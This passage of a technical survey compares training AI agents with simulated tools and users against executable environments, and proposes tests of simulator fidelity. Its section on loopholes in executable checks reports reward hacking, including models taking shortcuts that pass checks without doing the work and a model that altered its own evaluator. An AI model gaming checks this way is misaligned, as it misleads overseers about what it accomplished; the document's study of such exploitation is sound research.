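| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user based on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| User based on human data | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second user based on other human data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Both trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user. With the other two users, the assistant that trained with the role-playing user scores almost ten points lower than the other trained assistant, but still beats the untrained one.

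Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. Its 20-point gain in training therefore produced no measurable improvement for people. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons.

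Part of the lost gain may be due to the judges, because both assistants could have learned to please them. But both had the same judges, so this is unlikely to be why only one assistant improved for people. The study covered open-ended writing, without tools or a database. In a separate test on recorded conversations, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference to maths and programming, where there is usually a correct answer. Customer service falls between these, because a refund is either right or wrong but the agent has to get the details from the customer.

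Phan and colleagues ran a similar comparison in eight interactive environments. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to behave like real users, then tested both with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points, and averaged 29.54 compared with 26.10. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 was more than four points behind even with GPT-5.6, a closely related model, which suggests that it learned less in general and didn't just pick up habits specific to one user. Its lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that it exploited GPT-5.5. The agents weren't tested with people, so the results show only that MIMESIS prepared its agent better for other simulated users.

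All these experiments vary the user, so we can only infer that agents exploit the quirks of simulated tools in the same way. The theory of exploitable simulators and work on robots support this inference. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes robot controllers that practise in a learned model's predictions of what the robot would see. When the model predicts something impossible, the error gives the controller a false learning signal, and the controller can learn to exploit the model's biases instead of learning actions that work. A simulated tool that confirms an impossible refund gives an agent the same kind of signal, but the size of the effect could be quite different because a refund takes one call and a robot's movement takes many small steps.

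### Loopholes in executable checks

Agents also exploit code. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tools and recorded how often they took a shortcut that satisfied the check without doing the work. Rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, with the highest from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and early training, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

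Loopholes in code can damage training as much as a lenient judge can. In a training run described by Gupta and Joshi, a small model could alter its own evaluator. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks. Other loopholes do little harm. In a study of programming tests, accepting some wrong solutions raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

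A loophole in code works every time, so once an agent finds it, training quickly reinforces its use. A simulator's mistakes may occur only some of the time because its outputs are partly random. This can make each mistake harder to exploit, although there are likely to be more of them. Because a loophole in code is consistent, developers can also find and remove it. Thaman restricted what the agents could reach and change, which cut the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%) without reducing the number of tasks the agents solved. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

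## Training results with simulated and executable environments

Agents often improve after training with simulated tools, despite the simulators' errors. They beat agents trained with real tools in two published comparisons, but lost in the most closely matched comparison. Simulators worked best when they had learned from real responses, or had a recorded rollout or a known answer to follow. Some of the largest gains came from training agents to imitate a stronger model, and simulator errors seem to harm this kind of training less than they harm reinforcement learning.

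### The same tasks with code and with GPT-5

Wang and colleagues trained some agents on Agent World Model's tasks with tools that ran as code, and others with GPT-5 writing the same tools' responses. The agents with code tools trained on 3,315 tasks from 526 environments for up to 96 steps, although the largest agent trained for only 32.

| Model | Test | Untrained | GPT-5-simulated tools | Code tools |
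|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| 4B | τ²-bench (%) | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| 4B | MCP-Universe (%) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 8B | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| 8B | τ²-bench (%) | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| 8B | MCP-Universe (%) | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| 14B | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| 14B | τ²-bench (%) | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| 14B | MCP-Universe (%) | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

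The agent trained with code tools did better than the one trained with simulated tools in all nine comparisons, by between one task and 13 points. In four of the nine, the agent trained with simulated tools did worse than the untrained model, though in one case by only one task.

Training with simulated tools gave better results in some categories. The 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.2% of τ²-bench's telecom tasks after training with simulated tools and 23.5% after training with code tools. The two smaller agents also scored two to three points higher with simulated tools on the part of BFCLv3 that tests for hallucination. Wang and colleagues attribute their own agents' weakness on that part to the penalty for malformed calls, which also discouraged agents from declining to use a tool.

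In τ²-bench's retail tasks, by contrast, agents trained with code tools scored 9 to 15 points higher than those trained with simulated tools at every model size. The largest agent solved 65.4% of these tasks before training, 63.6% after training with code tools and 48.9% after training with simulated tools.

Code tools raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score by 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that need the fewest tool calls, but by only 1.1 points on those that need the most.

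### Whether the tools or the scoring made the difference

Wang and colleagues credit the consistent state that code maintains for the better results of the agents with code tools. But the judge for those agents also had more information, because it received a report on the database changes as well as the rollout. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5's role in producing responses in the simulated set-up but don't specify what decided the reward. The most likely scorer is a judge that received only the rollout, since there was no database to inspect.

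Their comparison of scoring methods helps separate the two explanations because it included agents that used code tools but were scored by a judge that read only the rollout. The 4-billion-parameter agent in this group scored 51.9 on BFCLv3 and 15.7% on τ²-bench, about as badly as the agent with simulated tools. The table splits the total advantage of code tools into two steps and averages each step over the three model sizes.

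| Change in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tools replace simulated tools; the judge reads only the rollout | −1.0 | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| The judge also reads the database changes | +9.3 | +7.3 | +0.7 |

On BFCLv3 and τ²-bench, the whole advantage appears in the second step. If the simulated set-up did use a rollout-only judge, the advantage on these two tests came almost entirely from the better-informed scoring, and consistent tools alone added almost nothing.

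This is an inference from single training runs, and the results vary more by benchmark than the averages show. At 8 billion parameters, the agent trained with simulated tools scored 4.9 points higher on τ²-bench than the one trained with code tools and a rollout-only judge, but 2.9 points lower on BFCLv3 and 4.5 lower on MCP-Universe. Training both agents with the same rollout-only judge would be a cleaner test.

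Even on this reading, executable environments keep a practical advantage because they have a database whose changes a judge can read. A simulator could instead write its own list of changes for the judge, but the models in EnvSimBench got the state wrong on more than three quarters of the calls that changed it. Developers might therefore gain little from building tools in code if they score rollouts without looking at the state.

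The length of the history used in training had an equally large effect. Agent World Model's agents normally see only the start of the conversation and the three most recent turns. When Wang and colleagues trained the smallest agent on full histories, still with code tools, it scored 55.4 on BFCLv3 and 15.9% on τ²-bench, hardly better than the untrained model. If the agents with simulated tools were trained on full histories, that alone could explain the smallest one's result.

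### Where simulation matched or beat real tools

The Simia experiments produced the opposite result on OfficeBench, a test of office work such as editing spreadsheets and calendars. Li and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate simulated rollouts. They trained it for 64 steps with reinforcement learning on tasks that use one application, then tested it on tasks that use two or three.

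| Training | Two applications (%) | Three applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the real office tools | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with tools simulated by o4-mini | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The percentages imply roughly 50 tasks of each kind, so simulation led by about two tasks in one column and three in the other, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to o4-mini's more helpful error messages. If they are right, a developer could get the same benefit by rewriting the real environment's messages.

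*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a clearer advantage for simulated search, here over a live search engine. The benchmark, WideSearch, has 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with facts from the web. Its main score, item F1, combines the share of required cells the agent fills in correctly with the share of its entries that are correct. An agent that started at 34.0 reached 50.3 with simulated search and 45.6 with live search during the first 60 training steps.

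During training with the simulator, the number of pages the agent opened per attempt rose from about 2.5 to 4.0, because the simulated search results left out the full answers. With live search the number fell to about 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. Both agents made fewer searches, down from about 5 to 3.5.

The better result may therefore come more from harder practice than from simulation. A short program could remove the answers from a live search engine's results, but the Qwen team didn't include that setup in its comparison. The two agents must also have trained on different questions, since a live search engine can't find facts about an invented world.

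Chen and colleagues report that agents trained with DreamGym, using only simulated interactions, matched agents trained in real environments, both with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that uses a critic. On WebArena, where reinforcement learning on the real sites is impractical, DreamGym beat every alternative by more than 30%. However, its simulator was trained on recorded rollouts, some from the public WebArena leaderboard, so it may already have been trained on the test websites' responses. DreamGym also generates harder versions of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, which gives GRPO the mix of successes and failures it needs.

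Chen and colleagues' most practical result came from combining both kinds of environment. An agent trained first in simulation and then in the real environment did over 40% better than one trained only in the real environment, while using less than 10% as much real data. Training in the real environment can also correct some of the habits an agent picks up from a simulator, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from such corrections.

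### Steering and the quality of the simulator

The Qwen team tested whether written instructions to the simulator affect the trained agent's performance. The team trained two agents with tools simulated by the same model, but instructed only one simulator to create particular difficulties, such as intermittent errors or incomplete results. It then tested both agents with real tools.

| Agent | Tool Decathlon (%) | MCPMark (%) |
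|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained with an unsteered simulator | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Trained with a steered simulator | 36.1 | 33.8 |

MCPMark has 127 tasks, so the agent completed about four more tasks after training with the unsteered simulator and about 16 more after training with the steered one. With steering, the agent improved most on tasks involving databases, Notion documents and files, where agents often have to change stored data. The agent didn't improve on GitHub tasks.

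The instructions also specified the final state that the task required, so the steered simulator was harder to work with and had more information about the correct outcome. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also didn't include an agent trained with the real tools, so it shows that steering improves a simulator but not that training with a steered simulator works better than training with real tools.

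The choice of simulator also matters. The Qwen team generated 4,000 simulated environments in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday work such as email and scheduling. It then trained the same agent with two simulators.

| Simulator | Simulator's score on AgentWorldBench | Agent on Claw-Eval | Agent on QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 65.4 | 47.9 |
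| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 50.8 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | 58.7 | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The general-purpose model scored eight points lower as a simulator, and the agent trained with it barely improved. Two simulators are too few to show how much fidelity an agent needs, but the result suggests that a purpose-trained simulator might work even where a general-purpose one, such as GPT-5 in Agent World Model, fails.

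### Why invented search results can teach an agent to search

Qwen-AgentWorld had its lowest fidelity score in web search, but search also produced its clearest training success. AgentWorldBench measures fidelity by comparing simulated results with what the real web returned. Training instead used invented worlds, which have no real pages to compare with, and the reward depended on whether the agent found the answer in the invented database.

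To answer a question about an invented phone, the agent must do much of what it would do on the real web, such as rewording a vague query, opening a promising page and checking one source against another. These habits carry over to real searches.

The Qwen team found a smaller benefit for a stronger agent. A 397-billion-parameter model that already scored 70.1 on WideSearch improved to 74.0, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 16.3 for the smaller model.

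A simulated shop is more constrained than a simulated web search because it must follow the real shop's rules as well as be consistent. Unlike a search, which changes nothing, it must also reflect every earlier change in its later responses.

This difference between reading and writing data fits the poor retail results with GPT-5-simulated tools, but no study has compared the two with everything else held constant. The gains on MCPMark's databases and documents show that simulation can also help with tasks that write data, at least when the simulator knows the required final state.

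### Imitation depends less on the simulator

In reinforcement learning, a false tool response can lead to reward for a bad habit. This can't happen in the same way when an agent learns by imitation, because a stronger model has already chosen the actions. Imitation produced nearly all of Simia's improvement on τ²-bench. The figures from Li and colleagues are averages over retail and airline tasks.

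| Model | Untrained (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |

Reinforcement learning with simulated tools added only 2.7 and 1.7 points, after gains of about 25 points from imitation. Li and colleagues did not run comparable reinforcement learning with τ²-bench's code tools, so these figures don't show whether training with those tools would have added more.

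Agents trained to imitate simulated examples did about as well as agents trained on the same number of real examples on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a mixed set of web and computer tasks, and did better on τ²-bench. But GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the simulated examples, while the real examples for τ²-bench came from APIGen-MT, which used GPT-4o as its agent. The simulated examples may have shown better behaviour because stronger models wrote them, regardless of where the tool responses came from.

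Simulation has a clearer advantage in the number of training examples it can supply. Qwen3-8B reached 49.3% when trained on 90,000 simulated examples, compared with 35.7% when trained on the roughly 5,000 original examples.

Apple's SimSAT pipeline also relies on imitation. To test how much the simulator's record of earlier calls matters, Lee and colleagues reran the pipeline with a simulator that received only the current call and the tool's description. AppWorld, one of their two tests, is a set of everyday applications that run as code.

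| Model | Test | Untrained (%) | Simulator without earlier calls (%) | Simulator with earlier calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AppWorld, normal tasks | 20.2 | 53.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | OfficeBench, two applications | 63.2 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, normal tasks | 25.2 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | OfficeBench, two applications | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.2 |

On AppWorld, both agents gained more than 33 points even from a simulator that couldn't track any changes. For Qwen3-8B, that was about nine tenths of the full gain. Much of what the agents learned from the examples evidently didn't depend on accurate state, such as how to read a tool's description or split up a long task. GLM-5.1, the model the agents imitated, solves 86.5% of the normal AppWorld tasks.

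State matters even when tools are simulated. Agents trained with a simulator that was given earlier calls did better in all 28 combinations of model and test than those trained without that history. Without it, Qwen3-8B did worse on OfficeBench than it had before training. An agent that repeatedly sees deleted items reappear may learn not to trust a tool's output.

Lee and colleagues didn't have GLM-5.1 produce examples in executable environments, so their results show that simulated examples work well but not that they work better than real ones.

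### How far the gains carry

A large gain on one benchmark can come with a loss on others. Xu and colleagues gave several 8-billion-parameter agents the same tests and listed Simia's agent as "Simulator-8B". VitaBench covers services such as food delivery and travel booking.

| Agent | Source of tool responses in training | BFCL v4 | τ²-bench (%) | VitaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | – | 44.0 | 30.0 | 11.4 |
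| Simia | Separate simulator | 19.8 | 38.5 | 1.8 |
| Agent World Model | Code | 44.3 | 31.2 | 10.2 |
| EnvScaler | Code | 47.1 | 32.9 | 15.8 |
| EnvACE | The agent itself | 46.0 | 36.7 | 16.0 |

Simia's agent did best on τ²-bench and far worse than the untrained model on every other benchmark. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Simia's office examples, its AppWorld score similarly fell from 20.2% to 2.5%. AppWorld expects Python code, so an unfamiliar format may have contributed to the drop.

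The narrowness of Simia's examples is a more likely cause than simulation itself, since SimSAT's simulated examples carried over well to applications the agents had never seen. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of variety by spreading 3,524 examples over different numbers of domains. Overall success rose from 62.5% with three domains to 67.7% with twelve. Executable environments need variety too. Training on ten of Agent World Model's environments made the agent much worse, while training on 100 improved it and training on 526 improved it further.

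EnvACE's agent has the highest average over the three tests, even though it never received a real tool response in training. On τ²-bench, it solved 36.7% of tasks, while the same model trained with standard GRPO solved 31.2%. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent learns to anticipate tool responses by practising writing them. But the agent still solved 35.5% when a separate model wrote the responses, so most of the gain doesn't depend on one model playing both roles. At 4 billion parameters, the τ²-bench score rose only from 27.9% to 28.5%, and the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 37.3 to 29.6.

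The Qwen team provides better evidence that prediction helps. It trained a model only to predict real environments' responses, with no tool calls, and then tested it as an agent. The model's WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2 and its BFCL v4 score from 62.3 to 71.3. Because the model learned from real responses, the result supports practice in accurate prediction more than practice with unchecked responses.

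Small differences in scores between papers mean little. Wang and colleagues found that the EnvScaler agent solved 32.7% of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, while Xu and colleagues found that the same agent solved 16.2%. This 16.5-point gap is larger than most of the differences between simulated and code tools.

### Which differences explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The agents that did worse in the Agent World Model comparison had the least help, because they learned by reinforcement learning alone, from a general-purpose simulator with no reported steering.

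| Experiment | How the agent learned | What the simulator had to go on | What decided the reward | Result of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model's tasks | Reinforcement learning | The same tasks and tools as the code version | Not specified | Worse than code tools |
| Simia on OfficeBench | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | A reference rollout from the real tools | The simulator, acting as judge | Slightly better than real tools |
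| Qwen-AgentWorld on search | Reinforcement learning | Training on real responses, steering and a known answer | The answer in an invented database | Better than live search |
| DreamGym | Reinforcement learning | Training on recorded rollouts and similar past experiences | The simulator | Level with real environments |
| SimSAT | Imitation | Earlier calls and the task | None; a judge selected the examples | Large gains, no executable comparison |

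Researchers tested only some of these differences directly. Steering, the choice of simulator and access to earlier calls each improved results when the agent and tests stayed the same. Better-informed scoring also improved results, but only with code tools. The advantages of imitation over reinforcement learning, and of reading over writing, are patterns across experiments that also differed in their models and tasks.

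The source of the reward doesn't fully explain the training results. Simia and DreamGym both produced gains on outside tests even though they let the simulator score the agent, which carries the greatest risk of shared errors. Simia's reinforcement learning lasted only 64 steps after extensive imitation, which may have left the agent little time to learn behaviors that the simulator wrongly rewarded, so a longer run could turn out differently.

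### The simulated user in the tests

A test with code tools can still be partly simulated. In Simia's τ²-bench tests, for example, GPT-4.1 simulated the customer at a temperature of 0. Agents in the same table usually had the same simulated customer, so their ranking is more reliable than their absolute scores.

The τ²-bench ranking can favour agents trained with simulated customers. Simia's agent trained on conversations with customers played by language models, while Agent World Model's agents trained without customers. Part of Simia's lead over Agent World Model, 38.5% to 31.2%, may come from this practice in conversation rather than from how its tools worked.

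None of these comparisons tested the agents with real customers. The gains on τ²-bench could be smaller with real people, as was the case for the writing assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing user.

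## Repairing a simulator and testing whether it is good enough

A simulated tool goes wrong mainly because a language model has to track what has changed and work out what should change next. Programs do both reliably, so developers can improve a simulator by moving more of this work into code. The smallest repairs change only the model's input, while the most extensive replace its responses with recorded ones.

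### Supplying the state and the tool's code

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a light repair that lists a task's earlier calls and their responses in the simulator's prompt. If 16 attempts look up the same customer, all 16 should get the same record. Each task has its own small set of tools, which keeps the list short. But the simulator still has to detect when a later change has made a listed response out of date.

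Liu and colleagues' EnvSimBench goes further by supplying the full current state and the tool's code with every call. A training environment could do the same by storing each predicted state for the next call, so the model would never have to reconstruct the shop's records from a long conversation. This would remove one cause of state drift, but wrong predictions would stay in the records. Even when given the state and code, frontier models got most state-changing calls wrong. EnvSimBench starts every test from the true state, so its scores don't measure how such mistakes would build up.

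A developer who has the state and working code can just run the code. Asking a model to predict the result makes sense mainly when the code can't run, for example because it depends on a service the developer can't reach.

### Training a simulator on executed calls

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,230 executed calls from environments outside the benchmark. It predicted the right state for 45.3% of the 400 test calls. The best frontier model scored 42.3%, or 43.5% with reasoning on. These percentages include the 100 calls that change nothing. The table covers the other 300 and gives the best frontier score without reasoning in each row.

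| Changes made by the call | Best frontier model (%) | Fine-tuned 4B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 80 |
| 2 | 28 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 44 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 to 12 | 28 | 12 |

The small model leads by only two to five calls per row on calls with up to four changes, and it fails like the others from five changes upward. Its main advantage is that it costs much less to run.

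The mix of training examples also matters. A version trained only on state-changing calls got slightly more states right overall (47.5%), but it got no responses right for calls that failed or changed nothing. It tended to report success instead, so in reinforcement learning it would confirm almost any invalid call. Recordings of capable agents probably contain few failed calls, so developers may need to add some.

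Liu and colleagues then used the small model in EnvScaler's pipeline in place of its large models. The number of environments that passed the quality filter rose from 191 to 204, and costs fell by more than 90%. They warn that this test is circular, because the filter overlaps with the small model's training data. A more lenient check would also pass more environments, so the count alone doesn't show that the 13 extra ones work.

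*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) describes a simulator trained on requests and responses from more than 7,000 real services. Its responses were closer to the real ones than those of models that relied on a prompt. Training on one kind of tool can also improve simulation of others. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, reinforcement learning on command-line responses alone improved the simulator by 5.0 points on tool calls and 11.5 on software engineering. But developers still need records of executed calls to train on, and records from existing services can't supply the rules of a shop that hasn't been built yet.

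### Letting code keep the records

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Env, a simulator in which a language model proposes changes to the environment's state but code controls what is stored. Before simulation starts, a model reads recorded rollouts and compiles a reference file of the environment's commands, record types, rules and typical responses. For each action the agent takes, the simulator uses this file and the stored state to propose a response and a list of changes. Code tries the changes on a copy of the state and rejects any that break the declared formats or rules. If the agent deletes report.txt and tries to open it ten turns later, the simulator can return the right error because the stored state includes the deletion.

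Long and colleagues compared Trace2Env with a simulator that relied on an ordinary prompt, using the same replay test as *From Word to World*.

| Environment | Simulator | Success when acting in the real environment (%) | Success in the simulator (%) | Success when replaying actions from the simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Ordinary prompt | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
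| SciWorld (science experiments) | Ordinary prompt | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

A developer who looked only at success in the simulator would choose the worse simulator in both environments. In one ALFWorld rollout, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the real environment doesn't support. The prompted simulator confirmed the move, so the rest of the rollout depended on a step that couldn't have happened in the real environment. Trace2Env left the box in the agent's inventory, and the agent recovered by using the supported command.

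The replay test added the reference file and the stored state together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In a separate test of single responses, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the simulator, the average score rose from 69.5 to 74.4 with the reference file alone, 70.8 with the code alone and 75.9 with both. Stored state probably matters more over a whole rollout than in this test, which supplies the true history. Trace2Env is also limited to what can be inferred from the recordings. If no recorded customer paid with an expired card, the reference file may have no rule about expired cards.

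Under a stricter division, code would make every change and the model would write only free text. In a simulated shop, for example, code would handle refunds, balances and order statuses, while the model would write product descriptions and reviews. The invented search worlds in *Qwen-AgentWorld* come close to this, because a database fixes the facts and the model writes the pages around them. *Klear-AgentForge* divides the work by tool instead.

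The code must keep its state, give repeatable results and be resettable, just as a fully executable environment must. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) sets these three properties as design goals for its imitations of Jira and Confluence, two office programs.

Some tools are hard to reproduce in code. *ToolVerse* (2026) turned tool descriptions into Python code with a small database and dropped about 20% of the toolsets, most of which relied on outside services, complicated real-time data or unusual side effects. These are natural candidates for simulation by a language model, although a fuller database might have handled some of them.

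### Replaying real responses

Where a suitable recorded response exists, the environment can return it instead of generating one with a model. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the other repairs. Fixed rules reject calls that name a missing tool or have invalid arguments, and sometimes simulate a network failure or a rate limit. The environment answers valid calls from a store of saved responses where it can, and uses a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 241,949 real requests and responses for new ones.

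The store also saves the model's own responses, which reduces costs but means an early mistake can recur in every later attempt. Reinforcement learning in this environment raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 31.9% to 49.7% on ToolBench, a set of tasks on online services. Yue and colleagues didn't train an agent with the real services for comparison.

Replay suits lookups whose results don't depend on the agent, such as last year's exchange rates, but not an account balance after a transfer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may make calls that nobody recorded, so the environment needs an explicit rule for them. If the rule is to return an error, training may discourage valid calls. If a language model generates the missing results, its errors re-enter the environment.

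### Testing the tools

No repair guarantees that a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose, and there is no standard test for this. A practical procedure could have six steps, ordered roughly from the one that needs the fewest resources to the one that needs the most. The order is a proposal, but most of the steps adapt published methods.

The developer first replays recorded real calls and compares the simulator's responses with the real ones, as in AgentWorldBench. For text domains, that benchmark uses the first and last turns of each rollout and three in between. A mistake in the first turn can affect everything that follows, and the last turn depends on the longest history. The comparison should ignore values that no simulator could predict. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), for example, removes timestamps and temporary identifiers before it compares repeated runs. State-changing calls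 need a separate score, since success on simple lookups can hide failures to update records in a combined score.

The second step is to write a value and read it back later. *WEFT* (2026) uses later reads to check updates in executable environments. Applying this check to simulated tools, with a delay of several turns, is a proposal. The developer might change a customer's address, make ten unrelated calls, and then request the profile. Repeating this with gaps of one, five and 20 calls would show how quickly the simulator loses changes. The developer should also read a few fields that no call has changed, in case the simulator has altered them. The test needs no real system, so it also works for invented tools.

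Third, the developer sends invalid calls and counts how many the simulator wrongly confirms. *WEFT* tests code with calls at the edge of what a tool allows, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* checks whether simulators return errors for impossible actions. A good set of test calls would include some with two digits swapped in the customer number and some that are correctly formatted but break company policy. It also needs unusual but valid calls, because otherwise a simulator that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

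If the simulator wrongly confirms none of 100 invalid calls, its true rate of wrong confirmations could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 calls, that upper limit falls to about 1%. A low average rate is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can find the one kind of invalid call that the simulator reliably accepts.

### Testing the user and swapping the simulator

The fourth step is to score the simulated user against its private instructions, using Jain and Sandhu's criteria. If the user has tools, code should also check whether it took the required actions, since their judge missed some omissions. Conversation length is easy to measure, and short conversations may be a warning sign. Across their seven user models, instruction fidelity correlated closely with the agent's average number of turns (r = 0.955), perhaps because users that reveal too much shorten the conversation.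 With only seven models, this correlation is a reason to look more closely at short conversations, but it can't replace scoring them.

Fifth, the developer replaces the simulator with a different one after training and checks whether the reward falls. This test showed that Zeng and colleagues' agents depended on one simulated user. Extending it to simulated tools is still a proposal.

Comparing gains is a better test for simulator exploitation than looking for a fall in reward with a second simulator, which may just be harder. For example, an agent might succeed 50% of the time with either simulator before training, then 70% of the time with the simulator it trained with and 55% with the other. Only five of the 20 points it gained carried over. The tasks and the scorer have to stay the same, and the second simulator should come from a different model family. Even then, two models can share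 a mistake, as several did when they rejected the valid wildlife sightings.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) set a similar minimum in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*: researchers who depend on simulated people should either justify the simulation with evidence from humans or report how their results change with a different simulation.

### Checking a sample in the real system

The last step is to run a sample of the tasks in the real system, or with people if the simulator plays the user. For tests with people, developers can compare success rates separately at each level of difficulty, as Zhou and colleagues did, so that overestimates at one level can't cancel out underestimates at another.

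Replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real system is a quick first check, but the agent can't react to real error messages. Having it attempt the task again in the real system is a fairer test. The sample should include several agents, to show whether they rank the same in both settings. At least one should have trained with the simulator, because a simulator may correctly rank agents that never trained with it and still overrate one that has learned its quirks.

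For two independent groups of n rollouts with a success rate of about p, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 60%, 200 simulated and 200 real rollouts give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the gap between the two success rates. With 400 of each, the margin is about 7 points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 740 of each. Suppose the agent succeeds in 65% of simulated rollouts and 57% of real ones. With 200 of each, this gap could be chance, but with 400 it probably isn't. If the true gap is 10 points, a comparison with 200 of each will detect it only about half the time, and one with 400 about 80% of the time.

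A developer should therefore decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable. If both success rates are the same with 200 rollouts per side, the true gap could still be almost 10 points in either direction. Repeated attempts at a few tasks are also weaker evidence about new tasks than the same number of attempts at different ones. At the $5 to $6.50 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, 400 conversations with people would cost $2,000 to $2,600.

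### What each option costs

A simulated tool needs a model call for almost every response, while a developer pays to build code only once. Agent World Model's 1,000 environments cost about $570 to generate, and its longest training runs had 96 steps of 1,024 rollouts, or 98,304 rollouts each. One of the cheaper models cost Jain and Sandhu $0.0175 per rollout as a simulated user. If a simulated tool cost the same, tool responses for each of those training runs would cost about $1,720, and building the code would be cheaper after about 33,000 rollouts.

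This is a rough estimate. The time people spend finding and fixing bugs would add to the cost of the code. Simulation costs more if the model reads a large database at every call, or consults a reference file several times before responding, as Trace2Env can. Stored responses and small specialised models reduce the cost of simulation.

For simulated users, Jain and Sandhu propose setting a required level of instruction fidelity and choosing the cheapest model that meets it:

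U*(q) = the user model U with the lowest cost C(U), provided that fidelity(U) ≥ q

| Required fidelity q | Cheapest qualifying model | Its fidelity | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.752 | $0.0063 |
| 0.84 | Gemma-31B | 0.845 | $0.0175 |
| 0.86 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.864 | $0.0558 |

With 1,000 tasks and 64 rollouts of each, one pass through the training tasks (an epoch) costs about $1,100 with Gemma-31B and $3,600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $11,800 and has lower fidelity than either.

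The extra $2,500 for Gemini may not buy any improvement, because its lead over Gemma is only 1.9 percentage points and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 5 points, with about 375 conversations per model. The averages also don't show differences between domains. In telecom, only Gemma-31B among the seven models has a fidelity above 0.75. It is also unclear how faithful a simulator must be to be useful for training.

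### Matching the simulator to the purpose

How much a developer needs to execute depends on what the results are for. The table's advice on writing tasks is cautious because the best results there came from a simulator that had access to the required final state.

| Purpose | What simulation can supply | What to execute or check with people |
|---|---|---|
| Producing examples for imitation | Tool responses and users for many varied tasks, while a strong model chooses the actions | Read-back and invalid-call tests of the simulator, and a test of the trained agent with executable tools |
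| Reinforcement learning on reading tasks | Search results and documents, including deliberately incomplete ones | An answer key from a database or another fixed record, and a final test on real sources |
| Reinforcement learning on writing tasks | Free text, rare faults and varied users | Every change to the records, the rules that limit those changes, and the state check behind the reward |
| Ranking agents | A first ranking, preferably of agents that didn't train with the same simulator | A sample of the same tasks with executable tools, and with people if the tasks involve conversation |
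| Making claims about real customers | Rehearsals that expose obvious faults before a study | Conversations with people who resemble the customers, and their own verdicts alongside a state check |
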